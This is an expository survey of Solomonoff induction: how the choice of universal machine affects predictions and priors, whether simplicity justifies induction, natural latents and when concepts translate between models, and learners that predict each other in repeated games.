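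We can also bound how often the predictions differ. Suppose an environment has complexity 100 on U₂, and so at most 1,100 on U₁. Adding the two error bounds from the convergence theorem shows that the expected sum of squared differences between the two mixtures' predictions is at most 1,200 · ln 2, or about 832. The expected number of steps on which they differ by 0.1 or more is then at most about 83,200.

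A difference of 1,000 bits is negligible over a billion bits of data, but over the first 1,000 bits it is the gap between predicting every bit perfectly and tossing a coin for each one. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every choice.

### Disagreement on a given string

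Given a universal predictor M₁ and any finite string, we can build a second universal machine whose predictor almost completely disagrees with M₁ about what comes next. For example, M₁ might give a string of a hundred 1s probability 2⁻¹², and then give another 1 probability 0.99 and a 0 probability 0.01.

Suppose U₂ first reads ten coin tosses. If all ten are 1s, it passes the remaining tosses to U₁. Otherwise it prints a hundred 1s and then 0s forever. U₂ is universal, because a prefix of ten 1s lets it run any program for U₁.

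| | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the hundred 1s | 12 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 0.99 | 0.0000002 |
| Total loss if the next bit is 1 | 12.01 bits | 22.01 bits |
| Total loss if the next bit is 0 | 18.64 bits | 0.001 bits |

If the next bit is a 1, M₂'s total loss is exactly ten bits more than M₁'s, and the two make identical predictions from then on. The construction works for any string and any original machine. M₂ always gives the continuation we chose a probability of at least 1,023/1,024, and its total loss never exceeds M₁'s by more than ten bits. If translating between two machines takes 1,000 bits, they can disagree in this way many more times.

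Sterkenburg explains why this is compatible with the invariance theorem. For two fixed machines, the constant matters less and less as we collect more data. But if we choose the second machine after fixing the data, the difference can be as large as we like. Changing the machine doesn't affect statements about growth, such as that a sequence's complexity grows in proportion to its length, or only to the logarithm of its length. But the complexity of a single string has no meaning independent of the machine.

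The probabilities of whole strings need not converge either. Sterkenburg considers two versions of M that each give weight 0.9 to a different computable sequence. Suppose the first favours all 1s and the second all 0s. The first then gives any run of 1s, however long, a probability of at least 0.9, while the second gives it at most 0.1. Both still soon predict the next 1 with near certainty.

### Sequences on which they never agree

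On some sequences, even the next-bit predictions of two versions of M never converge. Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine, there is another machine and a sequence for which this happens.

The proof uses the sequence α and the semimeasure ν that Hutter and Muchnik built to show that M can fail on a random sequence. Given any M₁, it defines M₂ as a weighted average of M₁ and ν. At infinitely many places where α has a 0, ν gives that 0 probability 1 and has at least a fixed positive share of M₂'s weight. M₁'s probability for the same 0 stays below 1 by a fixed amount, because α is random for the fair coin and so the coin has at least a fixed positive share of M₁'s weight. M₂'s probability for the 0 therefore exceeds M₁'s by at least a fixed amount at these places. Mutual domination still keeps their total losses within a constant of each other, so M₂ must predict worse than M₁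 on other bits, by enough to offset its gains to within a constant.

In a later chapter, Sterkenburg says the result holds for each pair of Solomonoff predictors. This claim is stronger than the theorem, and it can't be true of every pair of machines, because a machine that reads its program with 0s and 1s exchanged defines the same M as the original.

Like M's failures to converge on random sequences, this disagreement matters little for prediction in practice, but it distinguishes the versions of M from the family of rules that Carnap allowed in his inductive logic. Carnap's rules differ in how quickly they adapt to the observed frequency. The family includes Laplace's rule and more cautious rules such as (number of 1s + 50) / (number of bits + 100). These two differ by at most 0.045 after 1,000 bits and 0.0005 after 100,000, on every possible sequence. Carnap's rules agree with each other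 more reliably than the versions of M do, but they learn only frequencies.

### Choosing a machine is choosing a prior

One class of universal predictors comes from feeding coin tosses to universal machines, and another comes from mixtures over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Researchers had long known that predictors from the two classes dominate each other. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the two classes are exactly the same, setting aside the probability of the empty string. Sterkenburg calls this a representation theorem.

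One direction follows from how a universal machine works. If the code that selects a machine has k bits, that machine's output probabilities have weight 2⁻ᵏ in the sum, so M is a mixture with these weights.

The other direction starts with a mixture and builds a machine for it. If one semimeasure has weight 0.625, which is 1/2 + 1/8, its machine gets two codes, one of one bit and one of three bits. Every other semimeasure's machine gets its codes the same way. Because the weights sum to at most 1, the codes can be chosen so that none is the beginning of another. If a program can only approximate the weights from below, the construction adds codes as the approximations rise.

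Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing a Bayesian prior. Any reason to doubt that there is a single correct prior is also a reason to doubt that there is a single correct machine.

Wood and colleagues also show that some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate all the others without being universal mixtures. Every universal mixture includes programs that print some number of bits and then stop, so it must lose some probability after every string. Suppose we take any dominating semimeasure, set the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the first bit to exactly 1/2 each, and halve the probabilities of all longer strings. The result loses no probability at the first bit, so it is not a universal mixture. It still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, because halving only changes the constants, so it keeps all the guarantees that follow from domination. Wood and colleagues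 leave open whether universal mixtures have any advantage for prediction over other dominating semimeasures.

### A prior over machines

If no machine is privileged, we might average over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a predictor that does this. Its "hyperprior" gives every universal machine a positive weight, and the predictor uses the weighted average of the machines' versions of M.

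Young proves that this gives nothing new on a single sequence. Every such average is the M of some universal machine, since a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture. Conversely, every M is such an average. Any hierarchical average c is lower semicomputable, so it is one of the components of M. Removing part of c's weight from M and rescaling the rest gives another universal mixture, M′. M is then a weighted average of M′ and c, and c already covers every universal machine.

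Young also shows that letting the hyperprior cover non-universal machines does not enlarge the class, so the dominating semimeasures that Wood and colleagues found outside the class remain outside it. Averaging over machines does not remove the arbitrary choice, because someone has to choose the hyperprior.

The hierarchy does help when the data are separate sequences, such as a set of documents. M predicts one continuing sequence, and if we joined the documents into one, their order might introduce a pattern that has nothing to do with their source. The hierarchical predictor starts each document afresh and carries over only the weights on the machines. After each document, it multiplies every machine's weight by the probability that the machine assigned to that document.

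Suppose the source of the documents has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in the hyperprior. The predictor's total loss over the whole collection exceeds the source's by at most 1,000 bits, or an average of 0.1 bits per document if there are 10,000 documents. A fixed M that starts afresh on each document could incur the extra loss of identifying the source every time.

This bound requires the hyperprior to include the source itself. In a footnote, Young extends it to sources that are not in the hyperprior but that a machine in it can emulate, and counts the emulation overhead only once. That seems to be a mistake, because a machine that starts afresh on each document incurs the overhead every time. The average excess per document still goes to zero, because some universal machines give the source a weight arbitrarily close to 1, but the total excess may grow without bound.

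So data can partly determine the choice of machine. If two people with different hyperpriors condition on the same large collection of documents, they will make nearly the same predictions about new documents from its source. For a single sequence with no earlier data, they disagree as much as before.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth's dilemma, mentioned earlier, is that anyone who uses convergence to defend the arbitrary choice of machine loses that defence when they move to computable approximations.

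By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A second computable predictor may give that sequence a positive probability. If the sequence occurs, the second predictor learns it and the first never does.

Two predictors from the discussion of Putnam's argument show how this happens. One is Laplace's rule, and the other gives weight 1/2 to Laplace's rule and 1/2 to "0, 1, 0, 1, ... forever". Both are computable, so each counts as an approximation to M for some machine and time limit. As the alternating sequence continues, Laplace's rule stays near 1/2 while the other predictor becomes almost certain of each next bit, so their disagreement grows with more data.

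Neth also cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

We could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. They would then converge with each other, but they would all rule out certain computable sequences, and M was meant to rule out none. We could also reply that a person's real prior is M, and the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since whatever it represents and acts on is presumably computable.

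The dilemma seems to be a sound objection to the claim that approximations inherit M's guarantees, but it doesn't imply that good approximations will usually disagree. If two computable mixtures both contain the true environment, they still converge to it, and so to each other. Their agreement then depends on what the mixtures contain, as it would for any two Bayesians.

Changing the machine can also worsen an approximation's predictions much more than M's. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to match the mixture for one machine and tested on environments drawn from another machine's prior. If complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the prior weights can differ by a factor of up to 4ᶜ. The guarantee on average error keeps its form, but its constants grow exponentially with c. With c = 10, the factor can reach about a million, whereas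 M's total loss would change by about ten bits.

### Does simplicity do any work?

Li and Vitányi's textbook presents M's success as support for Occam's razor. M gives more probability to data that a short program can produce, and M converges to the truth in every computable environment, so a preference for simplicity appears to lead to the truth.

Sterkenburg uses the representation theorem to argue that this argument is circular. A predictor with M's preference for short programs is equivalent to a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. It converges for the ordinary reason that a Bayesian mixture learns any environment it contains. The argument therefore rests on the assumption that the environment is in the class, and shows only that the predictor succeeds under that assumption.

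He also proves that universal predictors can be defined without making shorter programs more probable. Suppose the tosses that form the program are biased so that 1 comes up three times in four. A program of twenty 1s then has probability 0.003, while a program of ten 0s has probability of about one in a million, so the longer program is more probable. With suitable universal machines, biased tosses still define exactly the same class of predictors as fair ones. A predictor doesn't have to belong to this class to succeed, because the dominating semimeasures outside it also converge to the truth.

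Defenders can reply that some preference of this kind is unavoidable. Positive weights on an infinite list must shrink towards zero, so at most a million environments can have a weight of one in a million or more. Hutter prefers the weights 2^(−K) because, up to a constant, they are as large as any lower semicomputable weights. Sterkenburg answers that every universal mixture can be written with weights that have this property, so the property does not single out any one mixture.

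The weights affect how soon M succeeds, which matters when data is finite. But defending the simplicity weighting on those grounds requires assuming that the environments we encounter have short programs on the chosen machine, and the convergence theorem does not support that assumption.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, rejects simplicity for a different reason, which is that a description's length is a property of the language and not of what the description does. He accepts that changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors for a pure predictor, but he thinks the problem is serious for agents that act. He instead prefers the "weakest" hypothesis that fits the examples, meaning the one compatible with the most possible outcomes. He reports experiments in which weak hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones. His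 proof that weakness is the best criterion assumes that all tasks are equally likely within a fixed vocabulary, so the choice of vocabulary matters much as the choice of machine did.

### The search for a natural machine

Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of machine to differ little. Solomonoff wrote in 2009 that he had long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw and had tried to find an objective machine. Neither he nor Kolmogorov found a principle for choosing one.

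In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines emulate them, since an unnatural machine should be hard to emulate. In his process, a machine reads random bits until they make it emulate another machine, and the process then moves to that machine and repeats. The fraction of time the process spends at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

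The method works when there are only two machines. If A turns into B with probability 1/1,024 at each step, and B turns into A with probability 1/2, then in the long run the process spends 512 times as long at A as at B. But Müller proved that there are no stable long-run fractions over the set of all universal machines. He argues that the reason suggests every other attempt to remove the dependence will fail too, although restricting the process to some smaller set of machines can reduce the dependence.

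Even a successful method would leave a gap in the argument for Occam's razor. Sterkenburg points out that M's guarantees hold equally for natural and unnatural machines. The argument also requires a theorem that predictors built on natural machines do better, and nobody has proved one.

Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for absolute simplicity and propose accessibility instead. They concede that any prior favours simplicity in some code, since we can always give shorter codes to the strings it makes more probable, and that a universal predictor can have any distribution we like over strings of a given length. Accessibility is how few bits it takes to point to something given all the information one already has. For example, writing out the text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters, but a computer with internet access can download it with one short command, and someone who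 has memorised the play needs only three words to specify it.

On this view, the right machine for a learner is one with access to all the information the learner already has. Two learners with different information should then use different machines and make different predictions from the same data. This gives a reason for choosing one machine over another, but the reason depends on the learner, and it does not settle which machine a learner with no prior information should use.

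## Do predictors that agree on the data share concepts?

Any two versions of M converge to the same predictions in every computable environment, but they may reach them through different internal variables. For example, the coin of unknown bias and the urn described earlier define the same measure, yet only the coin has a bias. In the 1970s, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known the general problem that two theories can make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe and still have completely different internal structures.

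Shared concepts matter when we want to use a predictor's model for more than its predictions. If the model's variables are unrelated to ours, we can't use it to answer questions about the things we care about, or state a goal in its terms.

### Translating between two given models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) presents an early method for translating between models. An agent's goal may refer to states and objects in its model of the world, which make up its ontology. If the agent adopts a better model, the new model may not contain them. For example, an agent that defines temperature by the movement of atoms may switch to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

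In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. To translate the goal, the method looks for two probabilistic maps, one from the new places to the old and one back. With good maps, we can translate a state from either model into the other, predict the effect of a step left or right there, translate back, and get nearly the right answer. The method scores each pair of maps by the total relative entropy between the original predictions and the translated ones, and searches for the pair with the lowest score.

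The best of ten searches matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires both models, so we can't use it to predict which concepts will survive a change of model.

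### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for concepts that must have a counterpart in any other agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but each explains the observations with their own latents.

A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. A latent is redundant if we can work out its value from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame. A natural latent has both properties. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium, because each part is enough to estimate the temperature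 and the detailed states of the two parts are otherwise unrelated.

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. These two quantities are also always equal. Independent quantities that could vary would sometimes differ, so both must be constant once Λ is fixed. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

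Real cases are approximate, and for these we need two measures of information. The conditional entropy H(Λ′|Λ) is the average number of bits still needed to specify Λ′ for someone who knows Λ. The conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is the average number of bits that X₁ reveals about X₂ to someone who already knows Λ. The first is zero if Λ determines Λ′, and the second is zero if Λ mediates exactly. In general,

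H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell prove their version with diagrams, but *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter, two-step algebraic proof.

1. Whatever Λ leaves uncertain about Λ′ is either something X₁ would reveal or something it would not. So H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁).
2. X₂ nearly determines Λ′, so Λ′ can reveal little about X₁ that X₂ does not. So I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂).

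Substituting the second inequality into the first gives the result.

### Which concepts are certain to translate

Suppose Alice has a natural latent, and Bob's latents fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂, which means that they mediate. Alice's latent is redundant, so by the theorem Bob's latents determine it. This holds even if Bob has never thought of Alice's concept. (Her latent makes sense in his model because it is a function of X₁, which they both observe.)

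Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. X₁ is a mediator, because once we know X₁ there is nothing left to learn about it, and the same is true of X₂. Bob could therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine it, which is the definition of redundancy. So if Alice's latent is a mediator, it is guaranteed to translate into every rival model if and only if it is natural.

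The first half of the argument uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent, so any redundant variable translates, including a useless constant. If her latent also satisfies mediation, it contains all the information that any redundant variable of Bob's could contain. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, so they are the same concept under different labels. The converse relies on allowing Bob to use raw data as his only concept. Few real models do that, so concepts that are not natural may often translate in practice, but this is not guaranteed.

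The theorem partly resolves the puzzle of the coin and the urn. After 1,000 draws, later draws depend on earlier ones only through the mixture of colours in the urn, so that mixture mediates between the first 1,000 draws and the next 1,000. Anything redundant across the two batches must therefore be a function of the mixture. For example, the colour drawn more often in the first batch is also the more common colour in the urn.

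The same reasoning applies to any predictor that reads the data in order. Its forecasts for the second part can depend on the first part only through what it has stored, so its memory is a mediator. If its forecasts agree with Alice's, its memory must contain her natural latent, though the latent may be very hard to extract. For example, the theorem would still hold for a predictor that stored the first part encrypted and decrypted it for each forecast.

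### Two batches of coin flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, records the median (the more common result), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, because both batches nearly always have the same median.

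The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A batch determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of 1/2, which covers about 6 per cent of the possibilities. In those cases the uncertainty is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

Their theorem includes the redundancy error twice, so its bound on the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.12 bits. The inequality above lowers the bound to 0.058 bits because the first batch determines its own median exactly, which makes one of the two redundancy terms zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

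The median translates well but is far from natural. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and most of it remains once we know the median. We could record more detail by dividing the possible frequencies of heads into equal ranges and noting which range the first batch's frequency falls in.

| Number of ranges | Uncertainty about the range, given the second batch | Information the batches still share, given the range |
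|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 4 | 0.16 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 16 | 0.72 bits | 0.6 bits |

Coarse ranges are easy to agree on but explain little of the connection between the batches. Making the ranges finer explains more of the connection but makes agreement harder. So even for a coin, "approximately natural" can mean errors that total more than a bit.

### Latents that the data never settle

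The bias never meets the definition of redundancy, because any number of flips only narrows it down. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker "stochastic" condition, under which we can learn almost nothing more about the latent from one observation once we know the other, but the latent can remain uncertain. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs over and skin that gets goose pimples, each depending on the temperature. If both change at the same threshold, we can learn from either one which side of the threshold the temperature is on, but not the temperature itself.

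In this example, the side of the threshold is an obvious deterministic latent. The 2025 post was meant to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one with errors of comparable size also exists. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it.

A year later, Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proved that for any two finite observations, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. He developed the proof with language models and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. Further work with AI soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2.

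The size of the constant matters for Carol's coin. The bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, because whichever batch we see first, we would learn half a bit more about the bias from the second. A constant of 96 therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits, a useless bound when the batches share only 3.9 bits. A constant of 2 would lower the bound to about 2 bits, and the sixteen ranges in the table already have a smaller error, about 1.3 bits.

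### The customer and the bartender

A Solomonoff predictor gives more weight to shorter programs, so we can also ask whether two such predictors find the same concepts in their shortest descriptions of the data. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) extends the theorem to this setting by replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. In its title story, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender checks by pointing to a picture of the same kind of drink, then serves one that the customer recognises as what they ordered. Both are Solomonoff predictors, and each has seen at most a couple of examples of what the other means by "one of those".

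The data are now strings x₁, ..., xₙ, one for each drink that both have seen. A machine produces each string from a common summary and a separate string of details. There are two conditions.

- Mediation: the summary Λ and the details φ₁, ..., φₙ are together within ε bits of the shortest input from which the machine can produce all n strings.
- Redundancy: for each string xᵢ taken alone, the summary Λ′ and some details φ′ᵢ are within ε′ bits of the shortest input from which the machine can produce that string.

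Suppose ten strings each consist of the same 1,000 random bits followed by 9,000 random bits of their own. The shortest description of all ten takes about 91,000 bits, and the shortest description of any one takes 10,000. A summary made up of the 1,000 shared bits satisfies both conditions. If the summary omits half of those bits, the details of every string must repeat them, which adds 4,500 bits to the joint description and breaks mediation. If the summary instead contains all the shared bits plus 500 that belong only to the first string, the joint description gets no longer, but the description of the second string alone includes 500 unnecessary bits, which breaks redundancy.

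If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, x is all the data, and O allows for a constant factor. The reasoning is the same as before. Λ has to contain whatever two or more strings have in common, Λ′ can contain only what all of them have in common, and so Λ contains everything in Λ′. If the customer's summary and the bartender's each satisfy both conditions, a short program can compute either from the other.

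Suppose first that the bar serves only vodka. The bartender makes a new drink by combining their summary with fresh random details. The customer's summary is nearly equivalent to the bartender's, so it compresses the new drink as well as it did the old ones, and the customer gets what they expected.

With several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender must also sort them in the same way. Suppose drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 have one natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 another, and drinks 6 and 8 a third, and that drinks in different groups share no information. Then only one sorting is possible, because two drinks belong together exactly when they share information. So when the customer points to drink 7, the bartender has the same group in mind and a nearly equivalent summary of it.

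The post contrasts this with a customer who sorts drinks by colour and a bartender who sorts them by alcohol content, so the customer wants a blue drink and gets a pink one. The theorem does not rule this out when colour and strength group the drinks differently, which is when people are most likely to misunderstand each other. If drinks 1 and 2 share only a colour, and drinks 2 and 3 share only a strength, all three belong in one group. But no natural latent covers that group, because drink 3 lacks the colour that the first two share.

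### When no natural latent exists

Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent need not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that we can compute from either of them. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) points out that typical distributions fail this test, including all non-degenerate Gaussian ones. Information theorists have long had two definitions of the information common to two variables. Peter Gács and János Körner's measures how much we can extract from either variable alone, while Aaron Wyner's measures how much we need to condition on to make the variables independent. Natural latents exist exactly when the two amounts are equal, but Wyner's is usually larger.

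*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) adds that one per cent of noise is enough to eliminate an exact natural latent. If X₂ is a perfect copy of a random bit X₁, the bit is a natural latent. If the copy is wrong one time in a hundred, all four combinations of X₁ and X₂ can occur, so the only variable that we can compute with certainty from either one alone is a constant, which can't explain the correlation between them. The bit is still an approximate natural latent, because X₂ determines X₁ to within 0.08 bits. How often such approximations are good enough in the real world is an empirical question that none of these theorems settles.

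A review of the bar post makes a related complaint, that the post doesn't prove natural latents exist in the algorithmic setting. The review suggests constructing an example by choosing a complex program Λ, feeding it long random strings, and treating the outputs as the data. This works only if the outputs reveal the program, as they do in the example of ten strings with a common beginning. If the program instead flips the bits of its input at positions given by a secret 1,000-bit key, the outputs look like unrelated random strings, and including Λ makes every description about 1,000 bits too long.

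The review also notes a similarity to sophistication, a measure from algorithmic statistics. The shortest description of a string is split into a part for its structure and a part for its random details, and the string's sophistication is the length of the first part. An elaborate pattern that appears in only one string counts towards that string's sophistication, but a natural latent leaves it out because the other strings don't share it.

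The post answers doubts about whether natural latents exist mainly by appealing to background knowledge. All drinks are liquids in containers, so no two of them are strictly independent, but they may be independent given what everyone in a bar already knows. According to the review, this claim needs more justification. The appeal also raises the same problem for the background knowledge, which the customer and the bartender must share. The post suggests that natural latents probably organise most of that knowledge too.

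### The same observations and the same machine

Both versions of the theorem assume that the two parties divide the world into the same pieces. The bar post calls this its most serious simplification, since the customer and the bartender already agree on what counts as a single drink. M receives one long sequence of bits, with no preferred way to divide it. Dividing it differently can change which latents are natural. For example, the contents of a room may be natural over the views from two cameras, but not over morning and evening footage if people move the furniture at noon.

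The algorithmic version also assumes that both parties use the same universal machine. A footnote allows for different machines by adding the length of the translating program to ε and ε′. This weakens the result more than it weakens the corresponding one about predictions, because a concept does not grow as the data accumulate. With an error allowance of 1,000 bits, for example, the result does not constrain a 500-bit summary at all.

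### Small disagreements about the data

So far we have assumed that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities, but real predictors almost never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the theorem can fail badly when two predictors agree only approximately.

A channel receives a random string of a million bits, X₁, and outputs another, X₂. Alice thinks the channel copies its input, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated. Bob thinks the output is unrelated, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to copying. The relative entropy between their forecasts is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would move either of them to the other's view. For Alice, the input itself is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the empty latent is natural to the same accuracy, so their concepts differ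 by a million bits.

Two versions of M can easily be 50 bits apart, so bounded regret alone does not ensure that they share concepts. But Alice and Bob agree only in a weak sense, since she is almost certain that the two strings match and he is almost certain that they do not. Two versions of M can't keep disagreeing this much in a computable environment, because the probabilities that each assigns to all future events converge to the true ones. For observations of a fixed length, this convergence also makes the relevant entropies nearly equal, so the theorem eventually holds to a good approximation. The counterexample is a problem mainly for predictors that haven't yet seen enough data.

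The post's partial repair constructs the latent by drawing a new value for each observation given the others. In the example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but what a given value implies about the data differs by only about 100 bits on average. A similar bound holds in general, though it gets worse as the number of observations grows. One commenter doubts that there is anything to repair. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists model the whole brain, so it seems right to the commenter that a little evidence can sometimes replace one set of concepts with another.

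### Concepts that depend on what people want

The review's other objection is that real categories depend partly on values. Two mushrooms may differ only in gill colour, a bit or two of information, but if one is deadly, people who eat mushrooms will want separate words for them. Natural latents treat every bit equally. The review suggests that rate-distortion theory, which studies how best to compress data when some errors are worse than others, might partly address this. The objection seems right about which concepts people name, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns whether a concept in one model has a counterpart in another, not whether anyone would use it.

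### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think minds converge on similar concepts by default, and give several kinds of evidence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers find interpretable variables inside neural networks. Engineers can also merge separate networks into one that works, although these networks usually started as copies of the same model.

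The best-known evidence about networks comes from *The platonic representation hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that compared the inputs different networks represent as similar. Wentworth and Lorell take it to suggest that modern networks largely converge on common representations, and their theory offers a possible reason. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two observations, so a system that can pass only limited information from one to the other will tend to represent the latent. They present this as an intuition and have not proved it.

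Similar representations are also weaker evidence of shared concepts than they may appear. Networks trained on much the same text and images could share patterns that come from the data set, and two networks can represent the same inputs as similar without having any single variable in common. A more direct test would be to find variables in one network that are approximately natural over two parts of the data and check whether they can be recovered from another network that makes the same predictions.

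## Can a predictor know an environment that contains it?

So far the environment's data has not depended on the predictor's forecasts. Suppose instead that the environment receives the forecast before each step and outputs the bit to which the forecast gives the lower probability, or a 0 if both have probability 1/2. As in Putnam's argument, the predictor's log loss is then at least one bit at each step. No forecasting rule avoids this, computable or not, even if it uses exact knowledge of how the environment works. The forecast determines the next bit, so the true probability of a 1 is either 0 or 1, and the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2.

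No forecast is correct in the adversarial environment because the true probability of a 1 jumps from 1 to 0 as the forecast reaches 1/2. Whenever the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast is correct. For example, if the environment responded to a forecast of q by producing a 1 with probability 1 − q, a forecast of 1/2 would be exactly right.

When the predictor is M, this environment is not computable, since M would otherwise learn it. It therefore doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, but the theorem gives no guarantee here. A world with a working copy of M in it contains something that no program can simulate. The theorem still applies if M's data don't depend on its forecasts, as when M predicts the weather on a distant planet. If the data do depend on them, the true environment may be outside the class that M covers.

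### Two learners in a game of matching pennies

Similar trouble arises when two ordinary learners try to predict each other. In matching pennies, players A and B each show one side of a coin in every round. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a single round of this game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2.

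Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who begin with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and choose the strategy with the best expected payoff. If each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses, a condition called the grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The condition works for the same reason that domination works for M. The opponent's strategy is one component of the player's mixture, so the mixture's predictions converge to those of that strategy.

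A prior can give positive weight to countably many strategies, but that alone does not guarantee the condition. The opponent's actual strategy is a best response to the opponent's own beliefs about the first player, so the class of strategies that the players consider must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

Suppose both players use Laplace's rule, each believing that the other tosses a coin of unknown bias. A plays the side that B seems more likely to show, B plays the side that A seems less likely to show, and a player who finds both sides equally likely plays heads.

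| Rounds | A plays | B plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | A |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | B |
| 4–6 | Tails | Tails | A |
| 7–10 | Tails | Heads | B |
| 11–15 | Heads | Heads | A |

In round 8, A gives heads a probability of 1/3, although B is certain to play it. The winning streaks keep growing by one round. Both players' forecasts approach 1/2, but neither player ever moves at random, so every forecast stays wrong by about 1/2. Someone who only counted heads and tails would think the players had reached the equilibrium. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

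Some small classes contain their own best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best reply is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class.

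### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

Nachbar proved that this difficulty is general. In many repeated games, the sets of strategies that each player thinks the other might use cannot meet all of the following conditions.

- Learnability: if the opponent used any strategy in the set, the player's forecasts would become accurate in nearly all rounds.
- Consistency: each player has a best response, or one as close to best as we like, in the set that the opponent considers.
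- Diversity: the sets include simple variations on their members. If one player might use a certain non-random strategy, the other might use the same strategy with the moves relabelled. For every random strategy in a set, the set also contains a non-random one that only makes moves to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.

The theorem covers matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, however much the players care about future rounds. It also covers any game without a dominant action (one that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does), if the players care little enough about future rounds.

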